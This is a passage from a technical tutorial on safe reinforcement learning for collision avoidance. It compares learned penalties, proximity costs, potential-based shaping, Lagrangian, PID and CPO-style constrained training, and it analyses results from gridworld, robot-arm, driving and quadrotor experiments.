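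The penalty and the values affect each other. A higher penalty lowers the values of risky states, which can widen the range and raise the penalty again. In the corridor, the highest value is 0, at the goal, and the lowest is at the start. An agent on the near path can expect to lose $8.7 + 0.224P$ points from there, so the penalty stops growing when

$$P = 8.7 + 0.224\,P,$$

which gives $P \approx 11$. This is below the 15 at which the agent would change paths, so it stays beside the hazard and keeps crashing in 22% of its runs.

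This calculation assumes that the agent estimates its values accurately. In practice, early errors may make the penalty larger, since the agent keeps the lowest value it has ever estimated. A longer path to the hazard would also make it larger. With ten more cells of open floor before the hazard, the lowest value would fall below −20, and the agent would take the far path. The learned penalty thus depends partly on trip length, which has little to do with how dangerous the obstacles are. An engineer who uses the algorithm should compare the final penalty with a break-even estimate for the riskiest shortcut.

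### Lava gridworld and Safety Gym experiments

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm with Q-learning in a lava gridworld, where the agent starts next to the lava and has to reach a goal. They compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Without slips, a relatively small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently and earn the highest returns. With more slips, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It also failed more often, which was unavoidable because some slips at the start lead straight into the lava.

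They concluded that a noisier environment needs a larger penalty, but the experiment shows only that their algorithm learns a larger one there. In the corridor, more frequent slips lower the break-even penalty. The learned penalty can still rise as slips increase, because slips lengthen runs and make collisions more likely, and both effects lower the values that determine the learned penalty.

The Safety Gym experiments used the level 1 Goal task, modified so that entering a hazard ended the run. They compared four agents. The first used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that restricts how much each update can change the policy. The second and third used TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which both train under a cost limit, set to zero here. The fourth combined TRPO with the learned penalty.

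TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all learned similar behaviour, earning high returns over short episodes that were likely to end in a hazard. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often, where failure meant entering a hazard or not reaching the goal within 1,000 steps. Its returns were lower, partly because the task also rewards any progress towards the goal, but its recorded paths show that it still learned to complete the task.

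The failure of the two constrained methods is surprising, since a limit of zero should rule out collisions. It may reflect the difficulty of learning under such a strict limit more than any general advantage of penalties. The same comparison with a limit of 25 is less informative, because if a run ends at the first hazard, its total cost can't exceed 1 and the limit never restrains the agent. Nangue Tasse and colleagues criticise earlier work for using such large limits. They are right that a method with a limit of 25 doesn't minimise the probability of entering a hazard, but the method only has to keep its total cost within that limit.

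In the 2023 experiments on a simpler task with a pillar, random actions had little effect on failures or returns, and the agent took a similar path at all three noise levels. But the 2024 summary of noise tests in Safety Gym reports that the agent learned a short or a long path depending on the noise. The evidence that the learned penalty adapts to noise is therefore clearer in the gridworld than in continuous motion.

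Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their method. Their theory covers only unsafe states that end the run. When they used the original Goal task, where the robot can drive through hazards and carry on, the agent still explored more safely than the others but struggled to earn rewards while avoiding hazards. The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts as much as hitting a child. They suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, which would allow paths closer to those hazards. The designer would then have to choose the scaling factors, which is part of the work the algorithm was meant to remove.

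The goal of the Minmax penalty is also extreme for a robot that has work to do. A policy that minimises the collision probability above all else would take the corridor agent as far from the hazard as the floor allows. Each step further away would add two moves, and the reduction in risk would soon become negligible.

### Charging for distance before contact

A proximity cost directly encodes a preference for distance. Suppose every step beside the corridor's hazard adds 0.3 to the normal step cost of 1. On a floor without slips, the near path has a total cost of 13 and the far path 12, so the agent takes the far path. No collision penalty could achieve this, because an agent that doesn't slip never incurs the penalty.

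The proximity cost also keeps the corridor agent from returning to the near path when it gets better wheels, as it did with a collision penalty of 20 alone. With the same penalty and a proximity cost of 0.3, the near path has a total cost of 14.3 at a slip chance of 1%, compared with 12.0 for the far path, so the agent takes the far path.

Hao tested a proximity cost on the simulated robot arm that reaches past two unseen pillars. The policy can still learn their usual positions from experience. The cost for each pillar depends on the clearance $c$ between the arm's tip and the pillar's surface:

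$$\Phi(c) = \Big(\frac{d_{\text{safe}} - c}{d_{\text{safe}}}\Big)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le c < d_{\text{safe}},$$

with $d_{\text{safe}} = 80$ mm. It is 0 beyond that distance and 1 inside the pillar. Hao multiplied it by 1.5 and subtracted it from the reward at every step. A step at a clearance of 10 mm then costs 1.15, a step at 48 mm costs 0.24, and both are large compared with the constant step penalty of 0.05. This is a potential field like the ones that classical planners use, but the robot needs it only during training.

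Thirty policies trained with the proximity cost kept an average minimum clearance of 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm for the thirty trained without it. The difference became important when Hao enlarged the pillars without retraining. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a collision, along with the results of a classical planner that reads the pillars' exact positions and size:

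| Pillar radius | With proximity cost | Without proximity cost | Planner with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (used in training) | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% | 90% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% | 90% |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 22.8% | 90% |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% | 90% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% | 90% |

A second version of the reward, with the proximity cost but no bonus for progress towards the goal, also stayed above 88% at every radius. At the training radius, the difference between the first two columns is not statistically significant. The wider margin helps only when the environment differs from the one in training.

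The policies didn't adapt to the larger pillars, since they couldn't observe them. The arm followed the same path to each goal at every radius, so each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by one millimetre. At a radius of 55 mm, the average minimum clearance was 22.9 mm and the arm collided in 5.3% of runs. The planner kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long.

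Observing the pillars was not enough to make the arm keep a margin from them. Hao's policies that could observe the pillars but were trained without a proximity cost collided in 13.5% of runs at the training radius and in 83.1% at the largest. A policy that observes a pillar's exact position can move the arm very close to it, and this reward does not penalize passing that close.

The proximity cost also removed collisions earlier in training. Half of the policies with the cost had stopped colliding for good by the first test, after 15,000 steps. Without it, 21 of the 30 policies stopped, half of these by 120,000 steps. The other nine were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps. A policy penalized only at contact has to hit a pillar to learn about it, while a proximity cost penalizes the policy several centimetres before contact.

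The margin lengthened the average path by about 19%, from 0.48 m to 0.57 m. At the training radius, 5.7% of runs with the proximity cost ended without reaching the goal, mostly when the goal lay at the far edge of its range. Hao repeated the comparison with two other learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The proximity cost again produced wide margins, but with each algorithm two of the 20 policies did not learn to reach the goal reliably.

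This evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used one simulated task and checked for collisions only at the arm's tip. The thirty repetitions make the effect convincing for this task, but a policy that has memorised the positions of two pillars is much less useful where the obstacles move.

### Why a larger collision penalty did not help

The original penalty for contact was only 0.2 per step, so one could fairly object that Hao compared the proximity cost with a weak alternative. The proximity cost also adds 1.5 to the penalty for contact inside a pillar. To test whether a higher contact penalty alone would produce a margin, Hao removed the proximity cost, raised the penalty to 5 and then to 10 (25 and 50 times the original), and trained ten policies with each.

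At a penalty of 5, the average clearance was 9.9 mm, almost the same as with the original penalty. At 10, it rose to 17.3 mm. Hao found that one of the ten policies with a penalty of 5 and two of the ten with a penalty of 10 still reached the goal safely in at least half of their runs at the largest radius, compared with all 30 policies trained with the proximity cost.

A collision penalty is the same everywhere outside the obstacle, so multiplying it by 50 does not by itself favour a wider path. A larger penalty favours a wider path only if errors or movements can turn a near miss into a collision. The corridor agent makes such errors, so a larger penalty moves it outward.

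Hao's task contains a little of this randomness, because the pillars drift by up to 15 mm and PPO explores with random actions during training. These would explain why the larger penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%. The average clearance of 17.3 mm is also close to the range of the drift, which is about what an agent should learn if drift is its main reason for caution. This may be a coincidence, since the pillars drift along only one axis. A pillar that grows by 25 mm after training needs a wider margin, but nothing in training would have penalised the agent for lacking one.

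Testing two penalty values doesn't rule out that another would work. Hao points out that a still larger penalty might produce the margin, or might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Adding realistic noise to the arm's actions during training would be a more informative test, because the noise could cause collisions when the arm passes close to an obstacle, and the penalty would then discourage passing that close.

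### Setting the proximity cost

The robot will keep a smaller margin than the distance set in the formula. Hao trained ten policies at each of four values of $d_{\text{safe}}$. The policies kept 25 mm of clearance at a setting of 40 mm and 57 mm at a setting of 100 mm, so the actual margin was around 60% of the setting. This happens because the quadratic cost is almost zero near the outer edge of the zone, so moving out by the last few millimetres barely reduces the cost and still lengthens the path. An engineer who needs 50 mm of clearance has to set a larger distance and measure the clearance the robot keeps.

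The weight of the proximity cost matters as much as the distance. Halving the weight from 1.5 to 0.75 reduced the clearance from 47 mm to 25 mm. Doubling it to 3 raised the clearance to 68 mm, but three of the ten policies never learned to reach the goal. A proximity cost, like a collision penalty, can therefore be too large.

Narrow passages make this more likely. If a doorway is less than twice as wide as $d_{\text{safe}}$, the robot incurs the proximity cost at every step inside it, even in the exact centre. If the total proximity cost exceeds the reward for reaching the other side, the best policy is to stay outside. A smaller $d_{\text{safe}}$ avoids this but also reduces the margin in open space, where the robot could easily stay farther from obstacles.

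A cost per step also rewards speed close to an obstacle, because a faster robot spends fewer steps there. This is the wrong incentive for a robot whose errors grow with its speed. Halving its speed beside a wall may make each error much smaller, but it doubles the total proximity cost. Multiplying the cost per step by the robot's speed corrects this. The total then depends on the distance the robot travels near the obstacle, so moving faster doesn't reduce it.

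### Why potential-based shaping cannot widen a margin

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

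$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. This *potential-based shaping* leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The extra rewards cancel out over a run. Discounted and added up over $T$ steps, they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. It depends on the starting state alone, so it is the same for every policy.

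In the corridor, a designer might give the ten cells beside the hazard a potential of −5 and all other states a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent loses five points when it enters the first of these cells, loses nothing more as it moves between them, and gets the five points back when it leaves. The rewards along the far path don't change. Both paths therefore have the same returns as before, and the agent prefers the same one. A crash also returns the five points, because the run ends in a state with a potential of 0.

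Hao's proximity cost also uses the symbol $\Phi$, but it applies in full at each step the robot spends near a pillar and is never offset later, so it can change which path is best. Hao also notes that, without further assumptions about the task, the potential-based form is the only one that guarantees an unchanged optimal policy. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko later extended this guarantee to potentials that change over time, so updating the potential as an obstacle moves doesn't create a margin either.

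Shaping can still help an agent learn sooner where the obstacles are, and a partly trained agent may keep a wider margin because of it. With enough training, the extra margin should disappear. Designers can easily mistake a reward for moving away from an obstacle, paired with an equal penalty for moving closer, for an incentive to keep clear. They can check such a term by adding it up, without discounting, over a trip that approaches the obstacle and then withdraws to the same distance. If the total is zero for every such trip, the term cannot widen a fully trained agent's margin.

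## Training with a limit on collision cost

A designer who would accept collisions in 5% of corridor runs can't reliably get that rate with a fixed penalty. In constrained training, the designer sets the 5% limit directly, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty while the agent learns. The designer still has to define the cost, choose the limit and the algorithm, and check that training has settled at the limit.

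### Choosing the cost signal

If a run costs 1 when it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the cost limit is a limit on the probability of collision. A fairly safe agent rarely collides, so its runs provide little information about that probability. On the corridor's far path, the agent collides about once in 170 runs, so more than half of all batches of 100 runs contain no collision. From such a batch, the algorithm can't determine whether its latest change made the agent safer.

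In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found a related problem in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. Costs there are so sparse that the agents underestimated future costs early in training and exceeded the limit. Li et al. considered this underestimation a greater obstacle than the way the agents explored.

A cost based on clearance gives the algorithm information about every close pass. But a limit on this cost has no fixed relation to collisions, so someone has to measure how the two are related. The final policy can also be worse. Li and colleagues tried costs based on a risk field and on time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if they kept their present course, in simulated driving. The agents learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than agents with a flat cost of 10 for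 any serious event. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car tended to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. Li and colleagues ran these trials informally and did not publish figures for them.

Contact and clearance do not account for speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 38 metres to stop and about 21 metres to move three metres sideways, even with ideal tyres. If the car is three metres wide and an obstacle of the same width is 20 metres directly ahead, a crash is already unavoidable, although the clearance is still large.

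Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, built a cost for this situation. They start with a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the car overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable, and negative otherwise. The *reachability value* $V(x)$ is the highest $h$ the car will meet from state $x$ if it is controlled as well as possible while the disturbances are as bad as possible:

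$$V(x) = \max\Big(h(x),\; \min_{u}\max_{w} V(x')\Big),$$

where $u$ is the control, $w$ the disturbance and $x'$ the next state. When $V$ is positive, the worst disturbances lead to a violation whatever the car does. The cost is zero while $V$ is zero or negative, and rises to 1 as $V$ grows.

Computing $V$ on a grid is impractical for a state with six variables, so Jiang and colleagues learned it from recordings. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres, which gave about 4.4 million data points after mirroring and shifting. The learning rule uses the disturbances that occurred in the recordings, not the worst possible ones, so the learned $V$ estimates what the car can avoid but doesn't guarantee it.

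They then trained a simulated car to pass a stationary obstacle and return to its lane, once with a reachability cost based on $V$ and once with a cost based on $h$ alone. Neither version collided over ten random seeds. The car reached the goal in 100% of runs with the reachability cost and in 70% with the other. Reaching the goal also required staying on the road and avoiding an excessive heading angle, so the benefit was in recovering after the manoeuvre. If each seed contributed one run, the gap is only three runs.

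Jiang and colleagues also tested the policy on a production car at about 15 m/s, on a slippery track with stability control switched off. In the one comparison they report, both the policy and a conventional planning controller cleared the obstacle. The peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees with the policy and 11.3 degrees with the controller, and the policy's peak yaw rate was about half the controller's.

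A worst-case cost works better for bounded disturbances than for slips. In the corridor, the worst case is that the agent slips towards the hazard on every move, which would eventually take it into the hazard from any row. Every state would then count as unsafe, and the near and far paths would have the same cost.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, propose a graded signal instead. If states are classed only as safe or unsafe, the signal is the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 50 steps ahead gives 0.61 and one 300 steps ahead gives 0.05. In an emergency-braking problem, their method violated no constraints and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. Their theory assumes that the environment itself has no randomness, so it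 doesn't cover random effects such as slipping on a floor.

### Choosing the limit

The usual Safety-Gymnasium cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps applies to the average over many runs, so a robot that spends 250 steps inside hazards in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, meets it exactly. The limit is also harder to meet on some tasks than on others. To meet it, a Point robot has to cut its cost from the level Ji and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO by about half on the level 1 Goal task and by 84% on level 2.

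Li and colleagues set a limit of 10 for the navigation tasks, which sounds stricter. But their episodes have 400 steps, each 2.5 times as long as usual, so the robot may still spend 2.5% of its time in violation. Their algorithm works with discounted costs, so they convert the episode limit $d$ with

$$d' = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.975$ and $T = 400$, a limit of 10 becomes 1.0. The formula treats cost as evenly spread over the episode, which is a poor approximation if the hazards are all near the start.

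### The Lagrangian method

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost. The Lagrangian method combines them with the limit $d$ in a single objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$, called the *multiplier*, converts cost into lost reward. Suppose that, for each policy, we choose $\lambda$ to make $L$ as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the product of $\lambda$ and the bracket is zero at the minimum, so $L$ equals the return. The policy with the highest minimized $L$ is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

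An algorithm can't try every $\lambda$ for every policy, so it alternates between two updates. During the policy update, it keeps $\lambda$ fixed. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, and maximising $L$ means maximising the expected sum of

$$r_t - \lambda c_t.$$

For a given $\lambda$, training is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of collision cost, so designers can use a standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC. They usually train separate value functions for reward and cost, because a combined function would become outdated whenever $\lambda$ changed.

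For the multiplier update, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$. To lower $L$, the algorithm moves $\lambda$ in the opposite direction with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

If the latest runs cost more than the limit allows, the penalty goes up. If they cost less, it goes down.

### The corridor with a 5% limit

The near path leads to a collision in 22.4% of runs and the far path in 0.6%. If the agent takes the near path in a fraction $q$ of its runs, its collision probability is $0.006 + 0.218\,q$. The fastest policy within the 5% limit therefore takes the near path in about a fifth of its runs and needs 11.4 moves on average, compared with 12 for an agent that always takes the far path.

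The multiplier settles at the break-even penalty of 14, because a mixture of the two paths can be optimal only where both have the same value. With a 1% limit, the multiplier is the same, but the agent can take the near path in only 2% of runs. If the limit is below 0.6%, the agent also has to travel two rows out in some runs, and the multiplier jumps to about 330. The final multiplier therefore depends on the least reward the agent must give up to avoid one more collision, and it may not change smoothly with the limit.

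In this mixed policy, the fifth of runs on the near path account for 90% of the collisions. The agent collides in 5% of runs overall, but the risk in each run is either 0.6% or 22.4%. Risk can also vary this way across layouts, with the agent taking large risks where a shortcut saves many steps and making up for them where the floor is almost empty. A limit on the cost of the worst runs restricts this more directly than a limit on the average cost.

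Switching off the policy's randomness after training can also push the collision rate over the limit. Under a 15% limit, the trained agent takes the near path in about two thirds of its runs. The mode policy, which always makes the most likely choice, takes that path every time and collides in 22.4% of runs. Under a 5% limit, the most likely choice is the far path, so the mode policy collides in only 0.6% of runs.

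### Oscillation and PID control

Suppose the corridor agent always switches to the better path at once, and the multiplier changes by ten times the difference between the collision probability and the limit. Then $\lambda$ rises by 1.74 per update when the agent takes the near path and falls by 0.44 when it takes the far path. Once $\lambda$ has reached 14, the agent alternates between one update on the near path and about four on the far path. The collision probability averaged over training is 5%, but the policy at each update collides in either 22.4% or 0.6% of runs. A designer who saves the last policy has roughly a one in five chance of saving the one that takes the near path.

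Real agents take time to change their behaviour, which makes the swings larger. If this agent needs ten updates to switch paths, $\lambda$ climbs to about 31 before it moves to the far path. After the switch, $\lambda$ takes 40 updates to fall back to 14, and the agent stays on the far path for another ten updates. Large neural networks can behave similarly, with long periods of excessive caution between bursts of collisions.

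*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives the falling multiplier as one of two likely causes of oscillation. The other is that an agent trained mostly outside the safe region has unreliable value estimates inside it. During each policy update, the method samples small changes to the agent's action. If the predicted cost is above the limit and a nearby action has a lower predicted cost, the method pulls the policy towards that action. The paper reports fewer violations and smaller swings in cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

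Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel addressed the multiplier itself in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). Engineers use PID controllers to hold a temperature or speed at a set value by combining a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Stooke and his co-authors noticed that the ordinary multiplier update is a controller with only the integral term, which adds up past errors and so reacts late. They added the other two. With $e = J_c - d$, the version that Jiang and colleagues use is, leaving out some smoothing,

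$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_p\,e + I + K_d\,D\big), \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + K_i\,e).$$

The proportional term $K_p e$ raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the violation ends. $D$ is the recent increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen, so the penalty can rise before the cost reaches the limit. When the cost stays at the limit, $e$ and $D$ are both zero and the multiplier depends only on $I$. PID control therefore changes the path training takes to its final state, but not the final state itself.

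In the corridor with a ten-update delay, let $K_i = 10$, $K_p = 50$ and $K_d = 0$. The proportional term adds 8.7 to the multiplier while the agent is on the near path, so the integral has accumulated less by the time the agent switches. If the multiplier is zero at the start of training, it takes 15 updates to fall back to 14 after the first switch, instead of 40.

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the car with the reachability cost and PID control reached the goal in 100% of runs, compared with 90% with the ordinary multiplier update. Early in training, its reward also fell less. With ten seeds, the difference in the final result may come from a single run, so the training curves are better evidence. PID control also requires the designer to choose three gains instead of one step size, and poor values can themselves cause oscillation.

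### Constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced CPO, which looks for the best small change to the policy that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. It does this without a multiplier that builds up over many updates.

Let $x$ be the change in the policy's parameters. CPO estimates the gradient $g$ of the return, the gradient $b$ of the cost, and a matrix $H$ that measures how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities. It then solves

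$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c - d + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The last condition defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be useful. After solving the problem, CPO tests the proposed change on its recorded data and shortens the step if the result is worse than predicted.

If the current policy is so far above the limit that no change inside the trust region would bring it back, CPO takes a *recovery step*. It ignores the return and reduces the predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows:

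$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

A corridor agent that starts on the near path would first take that path less often, regardless of the extra moves. Once its collision probability is below 5%, CPO can increase near-path runs again until the probability reaches the 5% limit. The trust region keeps the agent from jumping between the two paths, so it can settle on a mixture.

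CPO comes with a bound on the cost after each update:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted excess is 1,400. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100. For these typical settings, the bound is mathematically correct but gives no practical assurance, and sampling errors come on top of it.

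In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on Safety Gym. The Lagrangian agents generally gave up return to keep their cost near the limit, while CPO got higher returns but exceeded the limit in most tasks. Earlier studies on simpler tasks had found the opposite, and Ray and colleagues attributed the reversal to CPO's approximation errors. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use all these algorithms as baselines.

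Hazra and colleagues tested a newer alternative, IP3O, on Safety-Gymnasium in 2025 with the usual limit of 25. IP3O replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight, and its curved penalty gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. If $x$ now stands for the cost minus the limit, the penalty is $x$ when $x$ is positive and $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha} - 1)$ when it is negative, so the bonus can't exceed $\alpha$.

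Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if its weight is at least the optimal multiplier. The corridor is a counterexample. With a weight of 20 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bonus outweighs the extra moves until the collision probability falls to 1.4%, well below the 5% limit. The error is on the side of caution, and it would be negligible with a limit of 25 and the same $\alpha$.

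In the plotted results for the navigation tasks, IP3O's returns were competitive with or higher than those of the other methods, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it frequently exceeded the cost limit. Two other methods had higher returns but failed to find a policy within the limit. In the 2025 results, as in those from 2019, the agents with the highest returns often exceeded the limit.

### Learning from stored experience under a limit

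PPO and CPO are *on-policy* methods, which learn only from runs of the current policy. *Off-policy* methods such as SAC also reuse older experience, so they need fewer runs, which matters when each run takes place on a real robot. But the limit on collision cost applies only to the policy they are training, and they often collect data with one that explores more.

COX-Q, developed by Li and colleagues, also applies the limit to exploration. At each step, the agent shifts its action in a direction expected to increase reward. If the predicted future cost is below the limit, the algorithm shortens the shift as needed to keep the prediction from exceeding the limit. For example, if the limit is 1.0, the predicted cost is 0.8, and each unit of shift raises the cost by 0.5, the agent can shift its action by at most 0.4 units. If the prediction is already above the limit, the algorithm removes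 any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward.

On five navigation tasks, COX-Q had returns equal to or higher than those of the other off-policy methods, and its costs in training and testing ended below the limit of 10. The on-policy methods also stayed within the limit but had much lower returns. Most of COX-Q's gain came from better value estimates. The new exploration rule contributed little. Reward and cost pointed in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and a version without the rule performed about as well.

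The driving experiments give clearer figures. Li and colleagues trained each method once per scenario, then tested it in 2,000 runs. The last column counts collisions and road departures during training, added up over the three scenarios:

| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 331 | 183 | 195 | 14,179 |
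| SAC with multiplier | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC (exploration without a cost cap) | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

When overtaking, ORAC collided about as rarely as COX-Q, but it ran out of time before reaching the goal in 887 of the 2,000 runs, whereas COX-Q never did. COX-Q's cap on exploration made a large difference compared with ORAC, but it did not produce the safest training overall, because CAL had fewer unsafe events during training than COX-Q.

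None of these agents met its limit. Each serious event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows one event in 1,000 runs. COX-Q collided in 0.6% of runs at the intersection and 5% when overtaking, which are 6 and 50 times the allowed rate. Li and colleagues deliberately set an almost unattainable limit so that the agents would keep reducing their cost.

### A clearance limit for a quadrotor

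Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, set a limit on clearance instead of total cost. They trained a small four-rotor aircraft to fly to a target between four vertical cylinders of radius 0.7 m. Their simulator is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy would alter the flight path instead of estimating this by trial and error. The policy receives the positions and sizes of all obstacles.

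At each step, the cost depends on the distance $s$, in metres, to the nearest cylinder. Apart from some smoothing at the surface, it is

$$c(s) \approx \begin{cases} e^{-4s} & \text{outside the cylinder,}\\ 1 + \tanh(-s) & \text{inside it, where } s \text{ is negative.}\end{cases}$$

The cost is 0.14 at half a metre from an obstacle, 0.67 at 10 cm and about 1 at the surface, and it never exceeds 2. This upper bound let the multiplier settle. When Tan and colleagues used an unbounded cost from an earlier method, the multiplier kept rising throughout training, because flights through a cylinder raised it sharply, while safe flights had almost no cost and barely lowered it.

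An average over the flight would hide a brief collision, so they combine the costs of the $T$ steps with a *log-mean-exp*:

$$C = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\kappa c_t}\Big).$$

With a small $\kappa$, the formula gives roughly the average cost per step, and with a large $\kappa$, roughly the maximum. Suppose a flight of 300 steps has a cost of 0.9 on ten steps and 0.1 on the others. The average is 0.13, but with the paper's setting of $\kappa = 20$, the formula gives 0.73. In the paper's tests, the formula gave a randomly chosen flight with a collision a higher score than a randomly chosen flight without one 99.8% of the time. The summed cost did so about 70% of the time.

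The algorithm then combines the scores of 256 parallel flights with the same formula, but with $\kappa = 5$, which gives the worst flights much less weight than the previous step gives the worst moments within a flight. If 255 flights score 0.30 and one crashes with a score of 1.0, the total rises only to 0.32. The limit is 0.35, which corresponds to holding a distance of about 26 cm throughout a flight. With the other flights at 0.30, this limit would still allow just under 1% of flights to crash with a score of 1.0.

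Tan and colleagues tested the policies on 10,240 simulated flights with an obstacle between start and goal. Aircraft in this simulator can pass through the cylinders, so a flight can reach its goal despite a collision. Flight cost measures how far the aircraft deviates from the intended velocity and how smoothly it flies, and lower is better:

| Training method | Flights with a collision | Flights reaching the goal | Smallest distance, 5th percentile | Flight cost |
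|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted multiplier | 0.44% | 100% | 1.8 cm | 1.17 |
| Multiplier fixed at 4 | 99.23% | 100% | −66.2 cm | 0.34 |
| Multiplier fixed at 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | −4.4 cm | 6.76 |
| Multiplier fixed at 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | 8.1 cm | 12.05 |
| B2N, an earlier fixed-penalty method | 0% | 100% | 66.5 cm | 1.70 |

The adjusted multiplier started at 8 and ended at 2.29. A fixed multiplier of 4 is higher than that final value and should lead to a safer policy, but the policy trained with it collided in almost every flight. The average constraint scores were 1.122 for the policy trained at 4 and 0.571 for the one trained with the adjusted multiplier. With a penalty of 4, their combined costs are $0.34 + 4 \times 1.122 = 4.8$ and $1.17 + 4 \times 0.571 = 3.5$. Training with the fixed multiplier therefore missed a policy that was better even by its own objective, which may explain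 the collisions. The same calculation gives the same result for the multipliers of 16 and 32.

This is approximate, because the scores come from test flights, not training. It still suggests that changing the penalty during training helped the algorithm find a good policy, perhaps because the high initial value led the aircraft to fly around the cylinders early on. B2N, which had a fixed penalty, was the safest method in the test, so the comparison does not show that every fixed penalty fails.

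B2N's wide margin became a disadvantage when Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders and let the gaps shrink to 0.5 m. B2N reached the goal in 58.3% of flights, compared with 99.0% for the policy with the adjusted multiplier. Neither policy was safe here. In the worst 5% of flights, B2N went at least 38 cm into a cylinder and the other policy at least 19 cm.

The distances also overstate the clearance, because Tan and colleagues measure them from the aircraft's centre of mass. At a distance of 1.8 cm, the rotors of any ordinary quadrotor would already have struck the cylinder. An engineer would have to enlarge the cylinders by the aircraft's radius, as classical planners do. The average test score of 0.571 also exceeded the training limit of 0.35. One likely reason is that every test flight had an obstacle in the way, while the training flights had random starts and goals.

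The training simulator carries out each commanded rotation rate exactly. When Tan and colleagues moved the policy to Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, the average deepest intrusion into a cylinder grew from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. They then flew a physical quadrotor without further training, using motion-capture cameras to track its position. They repeated a tenth of the Gazebo test cases, and the quadrotor never entered a cylinder. On a circuit of twelve legs around four cylinders, it reached every waypoint but entered a cylinder by up to 8 cm on one leg. Physical objects stood in for the virtual cylinders in the policy's input, so entering a cylinder did not necessarily mean hitting an object.

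### Checking that training has settled

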